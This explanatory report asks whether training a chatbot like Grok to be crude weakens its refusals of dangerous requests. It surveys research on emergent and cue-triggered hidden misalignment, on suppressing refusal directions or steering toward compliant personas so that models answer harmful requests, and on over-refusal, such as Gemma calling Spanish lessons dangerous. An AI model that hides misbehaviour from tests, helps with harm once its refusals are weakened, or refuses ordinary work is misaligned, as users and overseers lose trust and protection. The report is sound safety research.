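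The effect of crude training has to be measured against a control trained on polite versions of the same answers. If a model's harmful compliance rises from 5% to 30% after training on vulgar answers, and the control rises to 27%, then vulgarity accounts for about three of the 25 points. One run of each would not establish even that, because runs with the same model and data that differed only in their random starting point ended up as much as 26 points apart.

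For xAI, training data without refusals may be a bigger practical risk than crudeness. A company that wants a funnier chatbot will collect thousands of examples in which the assistant cheerfully goes along with the user. If none of them include refusals, the hazardous-assistance limit may weaken even if every joke is clean. This would still be spillover, but the missing refusals would cause it rather than the humour.

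### Can a rude character still refuse?

Models can be trained to take on at least some rude characters. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to take on 11 different personas, including sarcastic, casual and poetic ones. They started with about ten handwritten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model acted out the persona to supply examples. The trained model then wrote reflections and conversations in character, which became further training data.

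The original Llama 3.1 8B flatly refuses when asked where to buy steroids. The version trained to be sarcastic jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and suggests legal supplements. Maiya and colleagues count both replies as refusals and say their training changes "manner" more than "content".

The example is attractive and roughly what xAI says it wants, but it is a single request about a fairly mild hazard, with no rate of harmful compliance before or after training. The sarcastic persona's description also includes deflecting bad questions, so refusing was part of the character from the start. A developer could copy that approach, but it makes the example a poor test of whether sarcasm alone is safe.

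*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives a reason to care which rude character a model becomes. After GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 were fine-tuned on short stories about people, the assistant picked up the characters' habits, especially from characters who resembled it. In one experiment, helpful characters often talked about bees and dismissive characters often talked about crows. The ordinary, helpful assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it picked up more from the dismissive characters.

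If this holds for a model trained to be rude, the same documents could affect Grok and a polite chatbot differently. Grok might absorb more from the insolent, rule-breaking characters in its training data, including habits that xAI never wanted. This is a guess, because talking about crows is harmless and the experiment did not test whether a dismissive assistant would pick up a habit of helping with crime.

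*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports the opposite effect, in which models became safer after training on statements from a personality questionnaire, with no examples of harmful requests. One sentence in the instructions allowed the model to decline a question, which might have taught it to refuse, but the safety gain remained when the researchers removed that sentence and trained the model again.

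Since training aimed at character can improve safety behaviour, it can probably worsen it too. But the improvement came from a form of adversarial training, which deliberately makes the task harder for the model as it learns, so the result isn't enough to predict what happens when a developer trains a model to be obnoxious.

### Toxic text at an earlier stage

All of these experiments changed a finished assistant or briefly trained an existing model further. Toxic text has a different effect when it is included much earlier, during pretraining, the initial training on general text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, the 4chan study, found that toxic pretraining data can make a model easier to detoxify. The study also includes a small test of harmful compliance.

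The models had about a billion parameters, and 4chan made up between 0% and 25% of their training text. About 10% worked best. On a standard test scored from 0 to 100, that model's toxicity before any clean-up was 49.5, against 41.4 for a model trained on no 4chan text. The researchers then steered both models away from toxic language by adjusting their internal activity as they generated text. Under strong steering, the 4chan model scored 2.6 and the other 19.8. The 4chan model also improved more under an ordinary method of post-training, ending at 27.5 against 38.9. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for the 4chan model.

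For harmful compliance, the researchers took 200 harmful requests and used an automated attack to try to make each model answer them:

| Model | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| No 4chan text | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan text | 82% | 38.5% |

Without steering, both models had almost no defence against the harmful requests. With steering, the 4chan model answered 15 fewer of the 200 requests than the other model, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The most cautious interpretation is that training on a lot of abusive text did not make the model noticeably more likely to help with harm, and may have made it slightly easier to protect.

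This is good news for a developer worried about foul language in a vast training set, but less useful to one who wants a foul-mouthed chatbot. The benefit came from giving the model a clear representation of toxicity and then steering it away from toxicity, and xAI would presumably want to skip at least part of the second step. The result also comes from tiny models with almost no refusal training, which are very different from Grok.

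### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

A crude model could pass even a well-designed test and still be misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that several popular remedies for emergent misalignment hide it in some models without removing it. These models passed the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With no system prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as a piece of code. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

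The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be non-technical. Researchers trained other models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and all the others were safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. *Story Imprinting* found that rudeness, which any chatbot could ordinarily encounter, can also be a cue. After training on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper giving bad advice after an insult, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one.

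Dubiński and colleagues also weaken one of the comparisons in the *Nature* paper. Models trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code had seemed fine. But when the test questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did. Including the user's request in the training examples therefore reduces misalignment but doesn't always prevent it, and the same may be true for a model trained to be crude only on request.

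#### The lines xAI blamed

In another experiment, the same researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while a system prompt told it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to make the model connect the bad behaviour with the prompt and behave well without it. It partly worked, but some innocent prompts also brought the bad behaviour back, including one that called the model "a maximally truth-seeking AI", which is almost exactly how Musk has promoted Grok.

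A prompt that encouraged political incorrectness produced especially high rates. Its wording was almost identical to two of the three instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, one about giving offence and the other about matching a post's tone.

That prompt triggered misbehavior in the model whose extra training included something bad, but not in GPT-4.1 without that training or in a version trained on secure code. The argument over xAI's explanation had lacked this comparison with a rival model. The result supports Ian Bicking's objection that changing the prompt doesn't turn a well-trained model into a Nazi.

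The result makes it harder to blame the July posts solely on a mistake in the prompt, but it doesn't show that xAI trained Grok on anything like insecure code. The test questions were also tame, whereas Grok was replying to real and sometimes hateful threads on X.

Safety tests of a model trained to be crude or provocative should include the settings where it behaves that way. A Grok that refuses weapons requests under a plain prompt might answer them during an obscene role-play if its crude training data also showed an assistant that never refused. The experiments on hidden misalignment show that a good score under one prompt is weak evidence of how a model will behave under another, but they used harmless questions, so they don't measure how often a model would comply with weapons requests in this way.

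### The experiments side by side

| What the model learned from | What the researchers measured | Result | What it implies for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | Answers to harmless questions; refusals | 20% misaligned in GPT-4o, but the models mostly kept refusing harmful requests | Hateful posts are poor evidence that Grok would help with weapons |
| Compliance with harmful requests (Betley and colleagues) | The same | More harmful compliance, little other misbehaviour | A civil Grok could still give dangerous help |
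| Thirteen sets, mostly bad advice (Domingues and colleagues) | Eight bad behaviours, separately | Abuse and dangerous content rose together; CBRN risk rose least | Bad data can weaken both limits at once |
| Factual answers with swearing (*Profanity causes emergent misalignment*) | Answers to harmless questions | A few malicious answers, none from the control | Swearing may make Grok a little nastier; its effect on dangerous help is untested |
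| Scatological answers (Bostock) and Woodruff's unpopular tastes | The same | Rare harmful answers from the first, 15.9% misaligned from the second | Harmless but odd data can change more than style |
| Ordinary polite instructions (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*) | Harmful compliance | Median rises of 15 to 22 points | Any new training can weaken refusals, so a test of crudeness needs a polite control |
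| A sarcastic persona (Maiya and colleagues) | Mainly style and character | A refusal in a sarcastic voice | Rudeness and refusal can coexist, though nobody has shown how reliably |
| 4chan text in early training (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*) | Toxicity; harmful compliance under attack | Easier to detoxify; compliance about the same or slightly lower | Having read abuse is much less of a worry than having learned to imitate it |
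| Insecure code, diluted or with an "evil" prompt (Dubiński and colleagues) | Harmless questions under different prompts | Near zero normally, over 20% with some cues | xAI should test refusals under Grok's crudest prompts as well as its plainest |

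## Do offensive speech and dangerous help share a mechanism inside a model?

The experiments that trained models to be crude seldom tested whether those models gave more dangerous help. Researchers can also check whether a model's offensive speech and dangerous help depend on the same internal activity or weights. None of this research used Grok's weights, so it can only show what is likely in a model of the same general kind.

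### Two accounts and their predictions

According to the persona account, a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and post-training makes one of them the assistant. Training that makes the assistant ruder may also make it more like the rude characters in that text, some of whom would also help people cause harm.

On the shared-refusal account, a model has one general tendency to decline requests, whether they are for obscene jokes or for help with weapons. Training the model to stop declining the jokes would weaken that tendency for all requests, even if its character stays pleasant.

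The accounts disagree about two kinds of training that are easy to confuse:

| Training | Persona account | Shared-refusal account |
|---|---|---|
| A rude voice that refuses the same requests as before | More dangerous help, if the rude character is also a harmful one | Little change |
| A polite voice that writes offensive material on request | Little change | More dangerous help |

xAI wants both a rebellious voice and fewer refusals on offensive subjects, so Grok could be exposed to either effect. Both accounts could also be partly true.

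### Directions and angles

Much of the evidence consists of measured angles. At any point in its processing, a model's activity is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a position in space. The difference between two positions is a direction. A refusal direction is usually calculated like this:

refusal direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

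Researchers can calculate a separate direction for each category of request, then compare two of them by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The score is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Take two invented models whose activity consists of only two numbers. In both, the average is (1, 2) for harmless requests and (5, 5) for hateful jokes, so the hateful-joke direction is (4, 3). The models differ on weapons requests:

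| Invented model | Average on weapons requests | Weapons direction | Cosine similarity with hateful jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | (4, 6) | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Separate | (−2, 6) | (−3, 4) | (−12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0 |

Suppose training a model to write the hateful jokes moves its activity five units back along the hateful-joke direction on every request. In the overlapping model, this shift also moves weapons requests 4.8 units back along their own direction, so they look almost harmless. In the separate model, it doesn't move them along that direction at all.

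The condition "whatever the request" may not hold in a real model, because training can teach it to treat different subjects differently. A high cosine similarity is therefore a reason to expect spillover, but not proof of it. Later stages of processing can also turn two different directions into the same behaviour, so a low similarity doesn't prove independence.

### OpenAI's "toxic persona"

The best evidence for the persona account comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The models misbehaved broadly, and the researchers wanted to know what had changed inside them.

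They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, and people can often work out what it represents by reading the text that activates it most. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features, so the researchers narrowed them down:

1. They gave the same 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and recorded how active each feature was.
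2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They strengthened each candidate in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and weakened the most promising ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether the misbehaviour faded. Ten features stood out.
4. They read the text that most strongly activated those ten.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. Among the fine-tuned models they examined, the change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the behavioural tests detected no problem.

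Several of the other nine features are more awkward for xAI because they involve sarcasm. One responds to long passages of sarcastic bad advice, another to sarcastic characters in fan fiction, and a third to scathing reviews. This doesn't mean that a sarcastic model will help with crime, because the features have different effects even though they overlap more than random ones would. Strengthening the toxic persona produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

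Misaligned models were also easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all the misalignment on their main test. Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, although some kinds of misbehaviour on a broader test did not quite return to normal. Quick recovery fits the persona account, in which the model only has to go back to a character it already knows, but it doesn't single out that account, because any shallow change would be quick to undo.

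In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) suggests why training on one bad habit might change a model's whole character. Some fine-tuning methods can change a model only slightly, so they may more easily amplify an existing character than build a new skill. If so, misalignment should be worst when the method has enough capacity to change the model's character but not enough to learn the task without changing it. Cundy tested 18 levels of capacity and found that misalignment peaked in the middle. However, only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions.

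A bigger problem with using the persona account to explain dangerous help is that a model can lose its refusals without taking on the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues also examined a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It had some narrow faults, including suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly misaligned. This result agrees with the findings on compliance-trained models in the *Nature* study.

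### When characters lose their detail

xAI wants an unusual combination, a character who is insolent about nearly everything but firm about weapons. The model has to keep that character distinct from the many insolent ones who aren't firm about anything.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning makes a model worse at telling characters apart and playing them consistently, which they call persona-model collapse. They asked models from four families to play 100 people and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, repeating each question ten times.

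After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. The models also contradicted themselves more when the same character answered the same question again, and their consistency scores fell by 75% on average. None of the four showed a detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so these changes did not reflect a general decline in ability.

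Costa and Vicente then measured the internal activity of one of the models, Qwen3-235B, as it prepared to play 1,000 characters. This activity varied along fewer effective directions after training on insecure code than it did before that training or after training on secure code. This fits the idea that the characters had become less distinct.

But fine-tuning on secure code did much of the same damage. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48% and lowered the average consistency score by 60%. Much of the loss therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind, and harmful content makes it worse. The study did not test rudeness, so its results bear more on the risk of heavily retraining Grok than on the risk of making it rude.

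In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped personality traits inside models and found that the arrangement barely changed when fine-tuning made a model misaligned. This finding and the previous one could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the distances between traits can all shrink while their arrangement stays the same.

### Where does profanity take a model?

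Hunter, who ran the experiment that trained a small Llama model to swear, later compared it with other misaligned versions of the same model. Hunter's *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a draft posted on an online forum, reports a direction for each of six models and the similarities between them:

| Training data of the two models | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, from two different groups | 0.853 |
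| Risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice | 0.746 |
| Profanity and malicious answers | 0.412 |
| Profanity and bad medical advice | −0.235 |

Hunter concludes that misalignment comes in several independent kinds, which would be encouraging for xAI. A model that learned to swear became, if anything, slightly less like the one that gave dangerous medical advice. But it was most similar to the malicious model, and though their similarity score of 0.412 is only moderate, it fits the worry that swearing makes a model's character nastier. Bad medical advice is also a poor proxy for weapons help, because it harms the user rather than helping a user who wants to harm others.

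The draft is too weak to settle the matter. It describes a dominant component shared by the models in its introduction, but argues in its results that no such component exists. In a discussion of the early results, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, Hunter confirmed that every training set except the medical one was run only once. The two medical models were nearly identical, which Hunter took as a sign that chance was not the explanation.

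Other researchers have found more convergence. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop the same internal representation of general misalignment. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* finds similar overlap in the changes to the models' weights.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* gives a reason not to rely on low similarity scores. A misalignment direction from one model could be used to reduce misbehaviour in models trained on other datasets. The researchers also caused misalignment with a very small change to the weights, and the direction of that change had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the main misalignment direction. Yet they found evidence that the two directions had similar effects later in the model's processing.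 There could be a connection of the same kind despite Hunter's low scores.

### From one refusal direction to several

The shared-refusal account stems from a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction largely controlled refusal in the models they tested. Suppressing it led the models to answer harmful requests, and strengthening it led them to refuse harmless ones, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the test and cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The direction was also much the same whatever task the harmful request involved. If all refusals depended on one direction, weakening a model's refusals of offensive jokes would probably weaken its refusals of weapons requests too.

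Later work complicates this picture. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, which they called concept cones, that could control refusal. They also found that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared two directions in Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, one for refusing harmful requests and one for refusing to reveal its own instructions. The directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees.

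The two kinds were also largely separate in behaviour. Disabling features linked to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused every request about its instructions. Disabling features linked to its instructions cut refusals of requests about them to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. The tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, but the effects were large.

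The harm-related features also affected the wording of refusals. When Khindkar and Povarova strengthened them during harmless conversations, Gemma sometimes refused ordinary questions, citing safety. For example, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish, saying that learning a language was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". The researchers think the direction found in 2024 is best understood as a mixture of components for different categories of refusal.

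So a model can become much less likely to refuse one kind of request and still refuse another. But questions about a model's instructions have little in common with requests for insults or for help with weapons, and they may be unusually easy to separate from harmful requests.

### Hate speech and help with crime

None of these studies directly compares refusals of offensive content with refusals of weapons help. The nearest is by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, who calculated directions for 11 categories of refusal. One category was hate speech and another was help with crime, though crime in general and not weapons in particular. The table gives the similarity between help with crime and four other categories in Gemma-2-9B:

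| Category compared with help with crime | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.917 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.809 |
| Professional advice the model isn't qualified to give | 0.795 |
| Requests too incomplete to answer | 0.402 |

Hate speech is closer to crime than any other category in the study, with a score not far below the 0.96 for the invented overlapping model. This result is the strongest single piece of evidence for expecting spillover.

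Some of the similarity might come from differences in style between datasets. The researchers took the hate-speech and crime requests from one dataset and the harmless requests from another, so both directions may include those differences. But they can't explain all of the similarity. Incomplete requests from a third dataset scored only 0.402 against the same harmless requests, while general safety requests from that third dataset scored 0.885.

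The results were less clear when Joad and colleagues changed the model's activity. Strengthening any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. When they suppressed the hate-speech direction, Gemma answered only 0.4% of the harmful or unsuitable requests it had been refusing, compared with 6.5% for a Qwen model and 19.1% for a Llama model. The figures were higher when they suppressed the crime direction, at 14.1% for Gemma, 48.3% for Qwen and 39.1% for Llama.

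Weakening the hate-speech direction in Gemma left nearly all the other refusals in place, but the 0.4% figure is one request out of 227, so refusals of hate speech must have survived too. The test therefore shows that two directions with a similarity above 0.9 can have quite different effects, but not that a developer could remove one kind of refusal and keep the other.

Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with extra features for particular subjects and styles. At one stage of Gemma's processing, 951 of the 1,000 features most closely linked to refusing hate speech were also in the top 1,000 for crime. This does not settle the question, because hate speech also shared 849 of its top 1,000 features with incomplete requests. Most of the overlap seems to come from the act of declining, whatever the reason.

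*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests the shared-refusal account more directly. The researchers trained models to stop refusing requests about one concept and found that the damage could spread to other areas. It tended to spread further between concepts that overlapped more inside the model. If the same pattern holds for the categories in Gemma, hate speech and crime would be one of the pairs most likely to affect each other.

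*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* also provides evidence against a neat boundary. In its tests, the parts of a model that amplified safe behaviour also amplified unsafe behaviour, and prompts with different implications for safety activated overlapping representations.

### Recognising harm without refusing

According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can represent a request as harmful without representing a decision to refuse it. Even when prompting had stopped a model from refusing, the model could still internally classify the request as harmful.

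*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) traces harm detection and refusal through the stages of a multilingual model. Signs that the model had detected harm were clearest in the middle stages, while the change that accompanied refusal grew much larger towards the end. The cosine similarity between the two never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. *HARC* (2026) likewise reports that the harm and refusal directions differ most in the late stages of Llama-3.1-8B.

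This could explain how Grok 4 reportedly described a nerve-agent request as dangerous in its reasoning and then answered it. It also means that a developer who loosens a model's limits on offensive speech can't check for spillover into dangerous help by testing whether the model still labels dangerous requests correctly, because it might label them all correctly and answer them anyway.

A model may use a shared mechanism to recognise offensive speech and dangerous requests. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction inside a model for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate and weapons. Together, these directions occupied a very small part of the available space, so the model seems to represent many kinds of harm with a few shared components. That may help it recognise unfamiliar dangers, but the finding is little evidence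 of whether it refuses them.

### The weights that write harmful answers

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request still has to generate the answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that disabling about 0.001% or less of a model's weights greatly reduced its ability to write harmful answers while leaving most of its other abilities intact.

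Of the categories the researchers tested, adult content and hate speech fall mostly under xAI's offensive-speech limits, while malware and instructions for physical harm fall under its hazardous-assistance limits. Weights that the researchers identified from malware alone also mattered for hate speech, physical harm and adult content, so offensive and hazardous answers share a mechanism at the level of weights.

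This mechanism is separate from refusal and from the toxic persona. Models without these weights could still recognise harmful requests and refuse them. Disabling the weights also did not prevent emergent misalignment, which depended on a different small set of weights.

The sharing may partly result from safety training. In models that had not yet received it, the weights behind harmful answers were much harder to separate from those behind ordinary ones. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the separation appeared gradually during post-training. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the mechanism is closely tied to the topics a model has learned to refuse.

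If they are right, a model might group insults with weapons because its developer taught it to refuse both. A model that had always treated insults as permitted might never group them. Loosening the speech of a model that already refuses both could then be riskier than teaching the distinction from the start. The researchers did not test this. Disabling weights shows only that both kinds of answer depend on them, not that training a model on one kind strengthens the other.

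### A compliant character can hold back refusals

The persona and shared-refusal accounts may describe different steps of the same process. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona and gave it 313 requests that it should refuse. Its refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. More than half of the replies were incoherent, but 42% gave real help. In a Qwen model, the refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

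The compliance and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Exact opposites would have a similarity of −1, so the measurements don't support the explanation that compliance is simply the opposite of refusal. When Zhong and Li cancelled the persona's influence at a late stage, Llama's refusals returned to 96.8%, while cancelling a random direction had no such effect. They conclude that the model still identified requests it should refuse, but the compliant persona kept this from affecting its response.

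On this view, a model has a general tendency to refuse, but its character partly determines whether that tendency has any effect. A model could therefore pass an internal check for an intact refusal direction and still give dangerous help when it adopts certain characters.

Compliance was the trait that mattered. It is different from rudeness and in some ways opposed to it, since a contemptuous character has no particular wish to please the user. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Musk himself complained that it had been too compliant and too eager to please. On this evidence, compliance is more worrying than rudeness, and a Grok that insults its users and refuses their requests might be safer than one that cheerfully does whatever they ask.

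That is only a guess, because Zhong and Li did not test whether rude personas refuse requests. They created hostile, arrogant, callous and evil personas but measured only their tone and coherence. Giving the hostile persona the same 313 requests would be a simple test.

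## How can a developer loosen one limit and hold the other?

In the models researchers have examined, refusals of hate speech and refusals to help with crime share much of their internal mechanism. A developer that loosens offensive-speech limits to make a chatbot cruder therefore can't assume that its hazardous-assistance limits will hold. It has to preserve them deliberately, by changing how it trains the model, what information the model contains, or the product built around the model.

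### Training a model to reason over a written policy

Ordinary refusal training shows a model many requests with the right response to each but doesn't state the rule behind them, so the model may learn the wrong one. If most of the dangerous requests in the training set were rude, for example, the model might learn to refuse rude requests rather than dangerous ones. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, a 2025 study, found that direct refusal training makes models rely on superficial shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar attacks.

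Deliberative alignment teaches the rule itself. OpenAI developed the method for its o-series reasoning models, and OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt and have a model reason about a request and respond. Save the request, reasoning and response, but leave out the policy.
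3. Fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it.
4. Apply reinforcement learning, with another model that has access to the policy grading the answers.

Training a model on a written policy suits a developer that wants to separate the two limits, because the policy can state a distinction that the model might not infer from examples. For instance, it can permit obscene jokes and forbid help with weapons. OpenAI trained its o1 model this way and reports that it resisted more malicious jailbreaks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But the two models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

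xAI says it fine-tuned Grok 4.20 in a similar spirit. The method addresses the fault that users saw in July 2025, when Grok 4 described requests as dangerous and then answered them, because the training examples carry the reasoning through to a refusal.

However, some unsafe behavior can remain after this training. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used reasoning written by seven teacher models to train six smaller ones. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers, and their internal states were closer to those of the original models during these answers than during safe ones. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first led to a harmful answer led to a safe one more than half the time. Choosing the answer that least resembled the original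 model cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark.

If the same is true of Grok, training it on a refusal policy may partly hide an earlier tendency to help without removing it. The smaller models had at most 14 billion parameters and were trained on reasoning generated by other models, so the problem may be milder in a large model trained on its own reasoning.

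### Pairing harmful and benign requests

xAI fine-tuned Grok 4.20, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful and benign requests. How well this separates the two limits depends on which benign requests a developer chooses.

Suppose a developer wants a ruder model and adds thousands of crude but harmless requests that the model should answer. Its existing weapons requests, which the model should refuse, are all politely worded. A model could then get every training example right by answering anything crude. To prevent this, the developer needs examples of all four combinations:

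| Wording | Harmless request | Dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | Answer | Refuse |
| Crude | Answer | Refuse |

If the four groups are the same size, a request's wording no longer helps predict the right response. The group of crude, dangerous requests is the easiest to forget, and it is also where a foul-mouthed chatbot would be most likely to fail.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal Tokens* how much such neighbouring examples matter, though they were tightening a limit. They trained a small Llama model to refuse questions about events too recent for it to know. Its refusal rate rose from about 0% to 15% on ordinary trivia questions and from about 40% to 50% in other categories. As few as 200 refusal examples had some effect. Adding one answerable question about a dated event for every refusal example stopped the refusals from spreading to other questions.

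A developer loosening its speech limits would need to do the reverse, mixing refusals of dangerous requests into the permissive examples. Jain and colleagues did not test this, but it fits the finding that polite instruction data containing no refusals makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. However, people have to think of the dangerous requests in advance, and a model may still fail to refuse a kind that nobody included.

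### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completions, the method that xAI has also drawn on for Grok. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the formula:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Take a question about how thieves steal cars, which OpenAI's policy lets the model answer only with a broad overview. With invented scores, four possible answers might compare like this:

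| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Instructions with some details missing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Overview of common methods, with advice for owners | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The overview is the preferred response whether the user is a thief or a worried owner. This avoids much of the problem with xAI's "clear intent" test, which a criminal can pass by not stating his purpose. OpenAI still uses intent in one case, when a user openly says he wants to do harm. The model should then refuse to give even the overview.

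Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to refuse with a safe-completion model that was meant to differ only in its safety training. Human reviewers judged both models' responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model more helpful 30% of the time. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an AI grader found the two about equally safe and the safe-completion model about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think its extra failures were probably less severe.

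The researchers also tested erotic and hateful prompts, so the study covers both limits. Because each category has its own written policy, OpenAI could in principle permit more erotica without changing its rules on biology. But the study counted erotic or hateful content that broke OpenAI's rules as a failure, so it can't show how relaxing those rules would affect the biology answers.

Safe completions depend on the grader identifying which details are dangerous. The study's method also scores each answer separately, so several acceptable overviews could add up to something more useful to a criminal. Its middle option, a high-level overview, is much more valuable for dangerous information than for offensive speech, because a novelist can use an overview of car theft, but someone who asks for a dirty limerick has little use for a summary of one.

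### Labelling refusals by category

Jain and colleagues mainly proposed giving each kind of refusal its own control. During training, every response begins with a special marker. One marker means the model will answer, and each of the others stands for a category of refusal. The model learns to produce a marker first, and it usually then answers or refuses accordingly.

The model assigns a probability to each marker, and the developer chooses how high that probability must be before the model refuses. For example, a model with separate markers for offensive content and weapons might give the offensive-content marker a probability of 30% for a crude joke. The model would refuse if the threshold were 20%, but would write the joke if the developer raised the threshold to 50%. The developer could do this while leaving the weapons threshold at 5%, without retraining the model.

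The researchers' version had a separate marker for each of five categories of refusal. Blocking one marker generally reduced refusals in that category and had little effect on the others. In another test, they set a threshold that made the model refuse more readily in two categories. Refusals in those categories rose by about five and eight percentage points, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With the same threshold, a model with one marker for all refusals refused 22.8% of the harmless requests.

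Of all the training methods, this comes closest to giving a developer separate controls for speech and weapons. But the researchers put every safety refusal in a single category, so they did not test that split. One of their results suggests how it might fail. Blocking the marker for requests that treat the model as a person did little, because many of these requests resembled those in other categories and the model refused them under another marker. A worse mistake, in the opposite direction, would be to give a request for a violent group's recruitment leaflet the loosened offensive-content marker instead of treating it as dangerous help. The close overlap between hate speech and crime inside Gemma is another reason to expect such confusion.

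A model can also answer after producing a refusal marker. In a test of the single-marker model, 29 of the 1,048 responses that began with a refusal marker went on to answer, though many of these answered harmless questions about the model's opinions.

Later researchers have made similar adjustments inside the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, which shifts a model's internal activity towards safe content for the relevant category as it generates text.

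### Prompts and filters

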